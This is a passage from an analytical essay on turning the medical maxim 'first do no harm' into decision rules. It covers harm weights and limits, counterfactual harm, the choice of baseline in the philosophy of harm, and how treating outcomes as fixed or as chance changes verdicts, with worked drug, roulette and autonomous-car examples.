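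*u*<sub>g</sub> × average effect − (*u*<sub>l</sub> − *u*<sub>g</sub>) × P(killed) − *c*

is above zero. If *u*<sub>l</sub> equals *u*<sub>g</sub>, the middle term disappears, and the physician simply checks whether the average effect is worth the cost.

The cost of treatment can outweigh the lives saved even when the treatment kills nobody. If saving a life is worth 1 and treating each patient costs 0.12, a switch that saves ten people per hundred and kills none scores 10 − 12 = −2. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculate the score separately for each group of patients with the same recorded characteristics. A physician could then use the new drug for younger patients and the old drug for older ones without changing the values of *u*<sub>g</sub>, *u*<sub>l</sub> or *c*.

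*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) proposes a limit on harm instead of a weight. It argues that because a policy for a whole population can rarely avoid harming anyone, a policymaker should seek the greatest benefit while keeping harm to an acceptable level. A limit of zero gives the strict rule. Any other limit can lead to very different choices from the weighted rule. If the limit is five deaths per hundred people, a drug that saves six of them and kills five is acceptable, but a drug that saves 90 and kills six is not. A physician with a harm weight of 2 would make the opposite choice in both cases. The limit prevents a large total of deaths but, unlike the weight, doesn't ensure that each death brings enough benefit.

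### Harm that comes in degrees

Most treatments affect more than whether a patient lives. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) extend the idea to outcomes that vary by degree, such as the severity of symptoms. They start from the counterfactual definition of harm, which they call the most widely accepted. Their version compares an action with a default action, such as giving a placebo, and choosing the default is a separate problem.

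The harm to a person is the amount by which the default would have been better for them, or zero if it would not have been better. Benefit is the reverse. If *U* measures how well the person fares, then

harm = the larger of 0 and *U*(default) − *U*(action)

benefit = the larger of 0 and *U*(action) − *U*(default)

Nobody observes what would have happened to a patient under the default, so Richens and colleagues calculate it with a causal model, a set of equations for how the outcome depends on the action and on unobserved factors. They set the action in the equations to the default and leave the unobserved factors as they were. Expected harm is the average harm over everything that might happen.

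Suppose one patient would live nine years on a new drug and four on the old one, and another would live five years on the new drug and eight on the old. The new drug benefits the first patient by five years and harms the second by three. The average benefit is 2.5 years and the average harm is 1.5, and the difference of one year equals the average gain in life. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility always exceeds that of the default by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Anyone who maximizes expected utility will therefore accept more harm in return for an equal increase in benefit.

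To change this, they subtract a further penalty of λ times the harm:

harm-penalized utility = *U* − λ × harm

Ordinary utility already includes each harm once, so λ equals *w* − 1. When λ is 1, *w* is 2, and the new drug in the example scores 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −0.5 years compared with the old drug, so the physician stays with the old one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes this rule as a generalization of one by Mueller and Pearl, who interpreted "first do no harm" as giving the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit.

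Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. A physician who gives harm any weight above 1 therefore prefers treatment 1. Richens and colleagues assert that doctors systematically prefer it too.

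Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a $100 loss would become a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant, which penalizes variance, never makes the trade, even though it could only help her, and cancels the investment if its aversion to risk is strong enough. A harm-averse assistant doesn't penalize losses that Alice would have suffered anyway, so it never reduces her expected return, and it makes the trade if its aversion to harm is strong enough.

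### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, fitted to the combined results of randomized trials, that predicts how much each daily dose reduces symptom severity. In the model, the response to the drug varies at random, so a dose that helps on average can still leave some people worse off than no drug would. They measured harm against a dose of zero and calculated the best dose with λ at 0, 10 and 100, which give harm weights of 1, 11 and 101.

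With no penalty for harm, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day. Setting λ to 100, which gives harm a weight of 101, lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues call the best dose highly sensitive to λ, but even this large weight reduced it by only about a tenth.

They also found that a patient gives up little benefit at a lower dose. One reduction in dose cut expected harm by 50% and the average improvement in symptoms by only 0.2%. A larger reduction cut expected harm by 90% and the improvement by 2%. Close to the dose with the greatest average effect, each extra milligram adds very little benefit but much more harm. Even someone who cares only slightly more about harm than benefit might therefore choose a lower dose.

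These percentages depend on a model's assumptions about what would have happened to each patient without the drug. One assumption is that the random part of a patient's symptoms would have been the same at a dose of zero. The trials cannot confirm this, and a different assumption could give a different estimate of harm for the same average results.

### Algorithms that cannot reason about counterfactuals

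Most machine learning algorithms pursue what Richens and colleagues call a factual objective, a score based only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any such objective, conditions can change so that the algorithm may choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its designers retrain it under the new conditions. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. The proof assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the person cares enough about outcomes that no action is preferable regardless of its result.

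Suppose the designers of a medical algorithm know that treatment 2 kills some patients who would otherwise live, so they add a penalty for every death that follows treatment 2. The algorithm then chooses treatment 1. Later the disease changes, so that treatment 1 kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 is harmless. Survival is still 80% with either treatment, so retraining on the new survival data does not change the algorithm's choice. Because the penalty still applies to treatment 2, the algorithm keeps prescribing treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. An algorithm with a harm-penalized objective and a correct causal model of the new conditions would switch to treatment 2.

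The dose model provides a second example. Outcomes vary more at higher doses, so an objective that penalizes variation in patients' outcomes at first selects a lower, less harmful dose. Richens and colleagues then suppose that outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and that the drug makes them more alike. The same objective now selects a dose with a smaller average benefit and more expected harm than the dose with the best average effect.

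The result shows that a damaging change exists for every factual objective, but not that such changes are common. An algorithm that simply maximizes the patient's expected utility can make the harmful choice only when another action has exactly the same expected utility, so a rule for breaking ties would prevent it. The harm-penalized objective passes the test under any conditions, but using it requires a causal model that is correct for those conditions, which ordinary outcome data cannot supply. Designers who retrain an algorithm with the right objective but the wrong causal model could still cause needless harm.

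### Whether the formula captures the principle

Mikhaeil objects to turning the maxim into a formula. In *The Application Matters* (May 2026), he argues that "do no harm" is "a moral commitment to respect each patient", not a constraint on optimal decisions. The Hippocratic text calls the physician a servant of the art of medicine, and Mikhaeil takes this art to be a craft that no one can practise by applying rules mechanically. He takes from Lynn Jansen the idea that physicians should refuse to harm a patient's health for some wider good. That refusal would also stop a surgeon from removing a healthy kidney from a patient who wanted to sell it, even if the money would leave the patient better off overall.

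The weighted rule depends on an exchange rate between patients, which a commitment of this kind does not obviously have. Mikhaeil contrasts the physician's concern for one person with an 1835 report on gallstone operations, in which four mathematicians advised statisticians to lose sight of the individual and consider him only as a fraction of the species. He also thinks that patients should weigh the benefits and risks themselves, and that statisticians should perhaps concentrate on estimating these and on reducing unequal access to treatment, rather than on finding the optimal decision.

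Koch and colleagues' earlier reply to the Russian roulette example also applies here. They argue that a utility function represents whatever the decision-maker prefers, and that a function that looks absurd in one setting may be reasonable in another. They imagine a judge who can release people awaiting trial or impose cash bail. About 83% of those released would not be rearrested, compared with 86% of those on bail. If a person's outcome under release is independent of their outcome under bail, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of people but causes the rearrest of 12% who would not have been rearrested if released. A judge who gives the second group twice the weight compares 14 with 24 and chooses release. Koch and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to express a concern about state coercion.

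The example is less clear than it looks, because much of the coercion falls on people who would not be rearrested with or without bail. Bail may put them in jail without preventing a rearrest, yet the formula gives them a score of zero. A judge who worries about them needs to include a penalty for imposing bail, which a standard utility can do.

The broader reply shows that a physician may use a harm weight above 1 without making a mathematical error, but not that physicians have such preferences or should have them. One commenter on Mikhaeil's post doubted that medical ethicists regard deaths caused by treatment as much worse than other deaths. People could also use the same formula for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Strzalecki notes that a family may find it easier to sue a hospital when a treated patient dies than when an untreated one does. A hospital that wanted to avoid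 lawsuits could base *w* on the cost of a suit.

The formula comes closer to Mikhaeil's view if each patient chooses the weight. Strzalecki reports that Mueller and Pearl allow an individual to use a harm weight above 1 but insist that a policymaker use exactly 1. With a higher weight, a patient who dreads death from treatment more than death from disease could refuse the new drug, and a physician who respected that refusal would be following the patient's values. But the physician would be overriding the values of other patients by applying the same weight to those who only wanted the best chance of survival.

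## Worse off than what: the choice of baseline

Two physicians who agree on a harm weight can still disagree about whether switching drugs does any harm, because they may measure harm from different baselines. One might compare the new drug with the current one, the other with no treatment. Philosophers defining harm face the same choice, and their test cases show what accepting each baseline implies.

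### Better off without it

Richens and colleagues based their definition of harm on the counterfactual comparative account, the most popular account among philosophers. On this account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Hanna's *Harm* (2015) compares how well off the person is with how well off they would be in the closest possible world where the act doesn't occur.

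A simpler test is whether the act leaves the person worse off than before. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, rejects this test with the case of a patient whose disease is getting worse. A treatment slows the decline, but the patient still ends up sicker than before, so the test wrongly attributes the decline to the treatment instead of the disease. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

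Some philosophers keep a historical baseline but count only the losses that the act itself causes. *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account of this general kind. That account would not count the treatment as a harm, since the disease causes the decline. Immerman objects with a case in which one person pushes another out of the path of a car, and the second person falls and skins a knee. The push causes the injury but helps overall.

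The counterfactual account handles both cases correctly, but it assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Wingårdh denies there is such a fact for most ordinary harms.

### Cases the account gets wrong

Critics most often cite preemption, in which an act does damage that something else would have done anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, borrow an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and the account implies that it did not harm him. In a similar case, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a man he would have dismembered if anger management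 had not taught him some restraint. The account implies that the choking was a benefit.

The drug example has the same problem. Suppose the new drug fatally poisons a patient who would have died of the disease on the old drug. The weighted rule scores his death as zero because he would have died either way, but his family could reasonably say that the hospital harmed him. For a physician choosing between the two drugs, however, zero is a sensible score, because neither would have saved him. Preemption is therefore a more serious problem for assigning blame than for making decisions.

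Another difficulty is telling harm from a failure to benefit, which *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) ranks among the most serious challenges to the counterfactual comparative account. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which few people would accept.

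Under the counterfactual account, keeping the old drug harms the patients whom only the new one would save, just as switching harms those whom only the old one would save. The harm weight then applies to both groups and cancels out, so it makes a difference only if one group's deaths count as harms and the other's as missed benefits. Some people use the distinction between doing and allowing harm to classify the deaths this way, but in the formula the classification depends on the baseline.

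Another problem for the account involves people who would not otherwise exist. Suppose a woman is taking a medicine that will impair any child she conceives this month. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child, but from a different egg and sperm, and so a different person. If she conceives now, the impaired child may have a life well worth living and could not have had a better one. Conceiving now therefore makes nobody worse off, yet most people think she should wait. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

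The strict rule gives the woman no reason to wait. Her child doesn't fit any of the four patient groups, because if she waited, that child would never exist and so would have no outcome to compare. Policies that run for decades raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they change who meets whom and which children are born. Anyone who objects to such a policy on behalf of the people born because of it needs a baseline other than what would have happened to them otherwise, such as a minimum standard of health that every child should have.

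### Harm relative to a comparison

The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks no single baseline is right. In *Harming In Context* (2005) and a later book, *Morality by Degrees*, Norcross argued that the basic moral facts are all comparisons. On this view, an act can leave a person worse off than one alternative and better off than another, and there is no further fact about whether it simply harmed them. When people say that an act did harm, they mean that it left someone worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversation.

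In one of his examples, a father's will leaves his son half of an estate. Without a will, the son would have inherited all of it, but he has been neglectful and deserves nothing. It is true to say that the will harmed the son when the conversation is about his plans to invest the whole estate, and true to say that it benefited him when the conversation is about his neglect.

Norcross defends this view partly by attacking fixed baselines. In his example, an agent finds a panel of 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99, that control how much a victim suffers. If she presses nothing, the victim will be in agony. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, each lower button reduces it a little more, and button 0 prevents it. She presses 99. If the baseline is her doing nothing, she has benefited the victim, which Norcross finds absurd when she could so easily have pressed 0.

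Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, accepts the verdict Norcross finds absurd, that pressing 99 benefits the victim, but denies that this excuses the agent for not pressing 0. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that the label "benefit" then has no moral importance, because a list of the options and their results already shows how bad the choice was. He also adds a bystander who would have pressed 0 if the agent had never arrived. In this case, pressing 99 benefits the victim compared with the agent's standing idle but harms him compared with her being absent. Eggleston had defended both baselines, but at most one can be correct.

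Eggleston's own objection is that contextualism would let a speaker truthfully make the very strange remark, "Yesterday I called that act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." Norcross answers that words such as "here" and "polite" work in much the same way. Other philosophers want to revise the comparison. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it hard to specify the appropriate alternative and prefers a theory that doesn't need one. Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, would give a special role to the alternatives that bear on the question a situation raises.

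If Norcross is right, "first do no harm" is not yet an instruction, because it omits the baseline for comparison. The weighted rule avoids this criticism because anyone who uses it has to name a baseline. But the meaning of "harm" cannot then justify the choice of baseline, so a physician who gives double weight to losses relative to the old drug needs some other reason for using that drug as the baseline.

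### Doing nothing, normal care and what people are owed

Immerman argues that the baseline should be neutral, involving neither help nor harm, and concludes that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been if the agent had done nothing to them. This gives the right answer about Bobby Knight, since the man would have been fine if Knight had left him alone.

Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply with the case of a man who kicks someone while singing him a nice song. The victim would have been better off if the man had done nothing, because there would have been no kick, so Immerman's account implies that the song was harmful. By the same reasoning, a painkiller would be harmful if a surgeon gave it during a botched operation. Johansson and Risberg also consider comparing each act on its own with doing nothing, but they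 reject this too. Two chemicals might each cause pain alone but great pleasure together, and injecting both would then count as two harms. The same problem would arise when doctors prescribe drugs in combination.

Medicine gives a further reason to doubt this baseline. The disease described earlier kills half of untreated patients, while the treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. *Quantifying Harm* objects that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Compared with that default, the drug saves 40 patients in every 100 and kills 10. The strict rule therefore requires the doctor to withhold it, and 30 more patients in every 100 die. The weighted rule requires withholding the drug only if *w* is above 4, so the objection has much less force against a modest weight.

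Doing nothing may be the most dangerous option for a moving vehicle. *Do no harm*, a 2024 paper by Sean Vaskov, Wilko Schwarting and Chris Baker on training control systems, measures harm against a default safe policy, such as braking, rather than against doing nothing.

Another possible baseline is normal care. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug with a placebo when the question is whether the drug is harmful, but comparing a doctor's decision with standard clinical policy when the question is negligence. Beckers and colleagues illustrate a problem with the second comparison using a case in which a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor did what standard policy required, so the comparison shows no harm, although the medicine plainly harmed the patient. Comparing the medicine with a placebo resolves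 this case, but it makes the baseline depend on the question, much as Norcross would expect.

A baseline can also come from what people are owed. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted by Tahzib in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, thought that acts or omissions can harm a person by leaving him "worse off after them than he should then be". On this view, a doctor who neglects a patient harms that patient, even though the doctor has done nothing.

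Immerman objects to a baseline of duty because people are sometimes obliged to do harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler does what duty requires, but still harms the dog. A baseline of duty would also make some moral theories circular, because a theorist who counts doing no harm among the basic duties cannot explain harm as a failure of duty.

### A default level of well-being

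Beckers and colleagues use a level of well-being, which they call the default utility, as the baseline instead of an action. They don't offer a general method for choosing it. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where tipping is normal, but merely fails to benefit the waiter in countries where waiters don't expect tips.

Their definition requires that the person end up below the default and that the act caused that outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, they ask what would have happened without the act, but they can hold some other facts as they actually were. In Batman's case, they hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

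One application of the definition involves an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The autonomous car will hit it in 8 seconds, and the manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take control. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence, and 0 if he hits the stationary car. The default utility is 1.

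Bob ends up at 0.5, below the default. He never hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the swerve, he is unhurt. The swerve therefore caused his injury and harmed him. But without the swerve he would really have hit the stationary car and fallen to 0. Beckers and colleagues reserve "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would have been at least as good for the person, so the swerve was not a strict harm. The manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

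Bob disagrees, because he believes he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Adding an alert to the list of options, with a utility of 1, turns the swerve into a strict harm. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options were available, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

The default can change the amount of harm as well. *Quantifying Harm* measures harm as the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. A customer with only $5 who tips $1 therefore harms the waiter by $4, even where $20 is customary. For the two treatments that both save 80% of patients, Richens and colleagues used no treatment as the default and found harm rates of 0% and 10%. *Quantifying Harm* uses a cure as the default and finds 16% and 20%. The milder treatment now counts as harmful because, of the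 20 patients in every 100 who die on it, 16 would have lived on the other one. It still ranks as less harmful, but the difference shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

Richens and colleagues object that, with a default utility, an act can never be harmful if the person remains at or above the default, so stealing from someone who is still comfortably off would be harmless. The default may also assume the moral conclusion it is supposed to support. *Quantifying Harm* considers a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. It takes everyone's current state of health as the default and concludes that taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms no one. But the five patients will die, which is worse than their current state. Leaving Billy alone is harmless to them only if the default includes their deaths. If the default were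 survival, the same definition would imply that the hospital harms all five by refusing to operate.

### Two hospitals and the same two drugs

Suppose one hospital uses the drug with 60% survival and another uses the drug with 70% survival. They have similar patients and the same evidence, and outcomes on the two drugs are independent. Both hospitals apply the weighted rule with *w* = 2, and each takes its current drug as the baseline and considers switching to the other. A third hospital has neither drug, so its baseline is no treatment. 50% of its patients survive untreated, independently of how they would do on either drug.

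| Baseline | Proposed change | Saved per 100 | Killed per 100 | Score at *w* = 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% drug | 70% drug | 28 | 18 | −8 | Keep the 60% drug |
| 70% drug | 60% drug | 18 | 28 | −38 | Keep the 70% drug |
| No treatment | 60% drug | 30 | 20 | −10 | Reject the 60% drug |
| No treatment | 70% drug | 35 | 15 | 5 | Adopt the 70% drug |

The first two hospitals are choosing between the same two drugs, and each keeps the one it already has. Ten more patients in every hundred die at the hospital with the 60% drug, only because of the order in which the drugs arrived. The third hospital would reject the drug that the first one keeps.

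The reversal follows from the formula. If a switch saves *s* patients and kills *k*, its score is *s* − *wk*. Switching back would save *k* and kill *s*, for a score of *k* − *ws*. Both scores are negative whenever *s*/*k* lies between 1/*w* and *w*. Here *w* is 2 and *s*/*k* is 28/18, or about 1.56, which is between 0.5 and 2, so a hospital will keep whichever drug it already uses. At *w* = 1 the range shrinks to a single point, and the baseline no longer matters. Under the strict rule, a hospital keeps its current drug whenever each drug would kill someone who would have lived on the other.

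With independent outcomes and a weight of 2, a new drug needs a survival rate above 75% to replace the 60% drug. With a weight of 5, it needs more than 88%. A hospital can even suffer for having started well. Suppose that a third drug appears with 76% survival. The hospital with the 60% drug adopts it, because the switch saves 30.4 patients per hundred and kills 14.4, for a score of 1.6. The hospital with the 70% drug refuses, because there the switch saves 22.8 and kills 16.8, for a score of −10.8. The hospital that was behind is now ahead. (Comparisons among three options can also go round in a circle.)

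### Whether existing arrangements deserve protection

A defender of the status quo baseline can point out that people build their lives around what they have. Norcross had plans for the whole estate, and American waiters depend on tips. Someone who loses a job may also lose a home, while someone who fails to get a job has usually not borrowed against it. This is a good reason to count many losses as larger than the matching gains. A standard utility function can include it, though, by rating the loss of a job as worse than never having had it.

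*Quantifying Harm* gives a medical example that supports protecting a settled state. A medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would raise this to 1 but has a small chance *p* of killing the patient, which has a utility of 0. If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default is 1, and minimizing expected harm favors surgery. If the patient has grown used to the medicine, 0.5 is a reasonable default. The patient should then stay on the medicine, because it does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5*p*.

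That is attractive for a patient who is content and doesn't want to gamble, but the preference is very strong. If surgery has a 1% risk of death, its expected utility is 0.99 against 0.5 for the medicine, yet someone who only minimizes harm still refuses the surgery. The argument also relies on a guaranteed outcome that is good enough, and a drug on which 40% of patients die doesn't provide one.

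Patients who are already doing well on the 60% drug have a claim to keep it. If their survival so far shows that the drug works for them, switching them would save no one and kill 18 of every 60. A physician who wants only the best expected outcome would leave them on it too, and would give the 70% drug to new patients. New patients have never taken either drug and have no settled expectations about which they will get. If they have a claim to anything, it is probably to good care, which favors the 70% drug.

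Changing drugs also costs money and time, because staff need training and the hospital may have to discard old stock. The hospital can subtract these costs, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do, without giving extra weight to anyone's death. Most of these costs arise only once, whereas the change saves ten more patients per hundred every year.

Existing claims are the hardest part of the defence to assess, because some are legitimate and others are not. A thief who has to return a painting is worse off than before. If the owner gains as much as the thief loses, the weighted rule with *w* = 2 and a status quo baseline lets the thief keep it. A defender will say the thief was never entitled to the painting. That is surely right, but it changes the baseline from what people have to what they ought to have, and applying the new baseline requires a theory of entitlement.

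People seem to judge outcomes against a default that depends on the situation. *Quantifying Harm* cites experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which participants chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether the setting was low-value or high-value, even though they knew the setting did not affect the odds. This helps explain why a status quo baseline feels natural, but it does not justify using one to decide which patients live. A hospital may have adopted the 60% drug only because it was cheaper the year the hospital opened, and the weighted rule would favor keeping that drug just as strongly.

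## How harm depends on what is treated as chance

When the two hospitals count 28 patients saved and 18 killed, they assume that each patient already has a fixed result on each drug, even if nobody knows it. Statisticians call these results deterministic potential outcomes. If potential outcomes are instead stochastic, each patient has only a chance of each result. Death rates are the same on either view, and a physician with a standard utility can ignore the difference, but under the weighted rule it can reverse the choice.

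### Two revolvers

Gelman and Mikhaeil demonstrate the reversal with Russian roulette. A player must spin the cylinder of a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and fire it once at his own head, so he dies with probability 1/6. If he could switch to a seven-chamber revolver, also with one bullet, the probability would fall to 1/7, so anyone who wanted to live would switch.

To apply the weighted rule, they give the player one potential outcome for each gun and assume that the two outcomes are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives the size of each group.

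| Group | Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always survive | Live | Live | 5/6 × 6/7 | 30/42 |
| Saved | Die | Live | 1/6 × 6/7 | 6/42 |
| Killed | Live | Die | 5/6 × 1/7 | 5/42 |
| Never survive | Die | Die | 1/6 × 1/7 | 1/42 |

With a harm weight of 2, they score +0.5 for a player whom the switch saves and −1 for a player whom it kills:

0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21

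The score is negative, so under the rule the player should keep the six-chamber gun. If 42 players used that gun, seven would die, compared with six if they used the other, so following the rule leads to one more death.

The problem arises only when the six-chamber gun is the baseline. In an earlier version of the paper, Gelman and Mikhaeil also compare each gun with not playing at all. Everyone who doesn't play is safe, so playing can't save anyone. The six-chamber gun therefore scores −1/6 and the seven-chamber gun scores −1/7, which is better.

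### How much safer a new gun must be

The example is a special case of a general condition. Let *p* be the chance of surviving with the current option and *q* the chance of surviving with the new one. If the outcomes are independent, switching saves a share (1 − *p*)*q* of people and kills a share *p*(1 − *q*). The weighted rule favors switching when

(1 − *p*)*q* > *w* × *p*(1 − *q*)

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) gives

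*q*/(1 − *q*) > *w* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Each fraction is the odds of survival, the chance of living divided by the chance of dying. The rule therefore requires the odds to rise by more than a factor of *w*. At a weight of 2, a drug needed more than 75% survival to replace the 60% drug because the odds had to rise from 1.5 to above 3.

The odds of surviving are 5 to 1 with the six-chamber gun and 6 to 1 with the seven-chamber gun. This is an increase by a factor of 1.2, so only a player with a harm weight below 1.2 would switch. A player with a weight of 2 needs odds better than 10 to 1. A gun with 11 chambers and one bullet gives exactly 10 to 1, which leaves the player indifferent, so the new gun must have at least 12. After switching to a 12-chamber gun, the player would refuse any replacement with fewer than 24 chambers, and after switching to a 24-chamber gun, any with fewer than 48. Under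 the strict rule, the player would refuse any gun with a bullet in it.

When deaths are rare, the condition is that the new risk of death must be below about the old risk divided by *w*. Suppose a vaccine causes a fatal reaction in 10 people per million, and a new vaccine causes a different, independent one in 3 per million. A regulator with a harm weight of *w* = 5 would keep the old vaccine, because the new risk would have to be below about 2 per million.

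The condition would change if the outcomes were related. If everyone who died with the seven-chamber gun would also have died with the six-chamber gun, switching would save one player in 42 and kill nobody, and even the strict rule would permit it. But for two separate guns, each with its own spin, it is natural to assume the outcomes are independent.

### Averaging before weighting

Gelman and Mikhaeil consider two ways to avoid the bad recommendation. The player could go back to a standard utility, but they call this too easy because it gives up the principle of doing no harm. They propose keeping the harm weight but applying it to each person's chance of survival instead of to the final result.

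The calculation then begins by averaging. The player's chance of survival is 5/6 with the old gun and 6/7 with the new one. Nobody's chance falls, so the change counts as a gain:

0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84

The score is now positive, and the player switches. (The paper prints the first gun's survival probability as 1/6 at one point, but its own sum uses 5/6.)

Both calculations use the same guns, harm weight and probabilities. In the first, the player weights every possible pair of results and then averages the scores. In the second, he averages the results for each gun and then weights the difference. If he averages first, the 5 deaths per 42 cancel against 5 of the 6 rescues before the weight applies, leaving one net rescue and no loss to double. The order also changes the result for the hospitals' two drugs. At a weight of 2, the switch from 60% to 70% survival scores −8 per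 hundred patients if the hospital weights first and +10 if it averages first.

A swap between identical guns gives another reason to average first in roulette. Suppose someone offers the player a second, identical six-chamber revolver. If the outcomes are independent, the swap saves 5 players in 36 and kills 5 in 36. Weighting first gives a score of −5/72, so under that rule the player should refuse the swap, even though it doesn't change anyone's chance of survival. Under the same rule, the player shouldn't spin the cylinder a second time before firing.

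The usual framework of potential outcomes leaves out this kind of chance because it assumes that a person who receives a given treatment would have the same outcome however the treatment reached them. Gelman and Mikhaeil drop that assumption for Russian roulette, where a player can spin and fire in the same way twice and get different results. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced potential outcomes in the 1920s, was already writing about such variation by 1935, calling it "technical errors".

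However, attributing the chance to the gun does not by itself change the verdict. In a second derivation, Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that a player always dies if the hammer falls on a bullet and always lives if it doesn't, so only the bullet's position is random. The score is still −1/21, because they weight each pair of results before averaging. Conversely, Koch and colleagues observe that someone who believed every outcome was already fixed could average first and get the same recommendation as someone who believed in chance.

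### Snakebites and genetic traits

Gelman and Mikhaeil do not always want to average first. They imagine a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The current antidote works perfectly except in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works perfectly except in the 1/7 with a different condition. The two conditions occur independently, and doctors must give everyone the same antidote.

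The numbers are the same as in roulette. Out of 420 patients, 300 would live with either antidote, 10 would die with either, 60 would live only with the new one, and 50 would live only with the old one. Ten fewer patients would die with the new antidote. But a patient's genes don't change from one dose to the next, so the switch would kill 50 particular people. Here Gelman and Mikhaeil would weight those deaths before comparing them with the lives saved. At a weight of 2, the 50 deaths count as 100 against 60 lives saved, so the rule keeps the old antidote.

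They offer a moral reason for treating the cases differently. Someone might prefer the status quo in medicine because replacing it is a kind of social engineering that reduces people's control over their own lives. They argue that this reason does not apply to roulette, since switching guns "does not harm any identifiable patient".

But in their own example, nobody can identify the victims of the new antidote either. They say the choice is equivalent to treating a single patient whose genetic conditions are unknown. For that patient, the two antidotes offer exactly the same chances as the two guns. The remaining difference is that somebody could in principle discover the patient's genes, perhaps from a blood sample after death. It is hard to see why a person with a fresh snakebite should accept a higher risk of dying because of that possibility.

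The difference matters more to a health service that will treat snakebites for years. If genes determine who dies, researchers can look for a test that would let doctors choose the right antidote for each patient and save 410 of the 420. No test could help a player choose between the guns. The possibility of a genetic test is a good reason to pay for research, but not to use the deadlier antidote in the meantime.

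### Social Security numbers

The next case has fixed outcomes that look random. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. If it intervenes, it will instead lose every customer whose number is divisible by 7. In any run of 42 consecutive numbers, the company keeps 30 customers and loses one whether or not it intervenes. By intervening, it keeps six customers it would otherwise have lost and loses five it would otherwise have kept.

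A Social Security number is as fixed as a gene, so this case resembles the snakebite. Yet Gelman and Mikhaeil think the company could reasonably treat the losses as chance, because customers in the four groups don't differ in any way that matters to it. They conclude that the right model depends on why someone wanted an asymmetric utility. A company might want one because it loses more money when an old customer leaves than it gains from a new one, or because change itself is expensive.

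This fits awkwardly with what Gelman and Mikhaeil say about identifiable patients. Customers can look up their own numbers, so the victims are easier to identify here than in any of the other cases. Suppose the numbers decided which patients died on a new drug. A patient with a number ending in 49 might check whether it was divisible by 7, find that it was, and know that the switch would be fatal. He would hardly agree that his death was a matter of chance just because his number had no medical meaning. The hospital should weight first if it aims to protect identifiable people, and average first if it aims to protect groups that differ in some medically relevant way. Gelman and Mikhaeil appeal to both aims without saying which should take priority when the two conflict.

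### Headaches

Most treatments involve both fixed differences between people and chance within each person. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe patients with migraines, which never respond to the current treatment, and patients with other headaches, which sometimes do. A new treatment helps some migraine patients but works less well for patients with other headaches. Gelman and Mikhaeil would regard the type of headache as fixed, even when the doctor doesn't know it, and a non-migraine patient's response as chance.

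Suppose 30 of 100 patients have migraines and 70 have other headaches. The current treatment relieves no migraines and 60% of other headaches. The new one relieves 50% of each, so it would relieve 50 patients instead of 42. How much harm the new treatment does depends on what the doctor treats as fact and what as chance.

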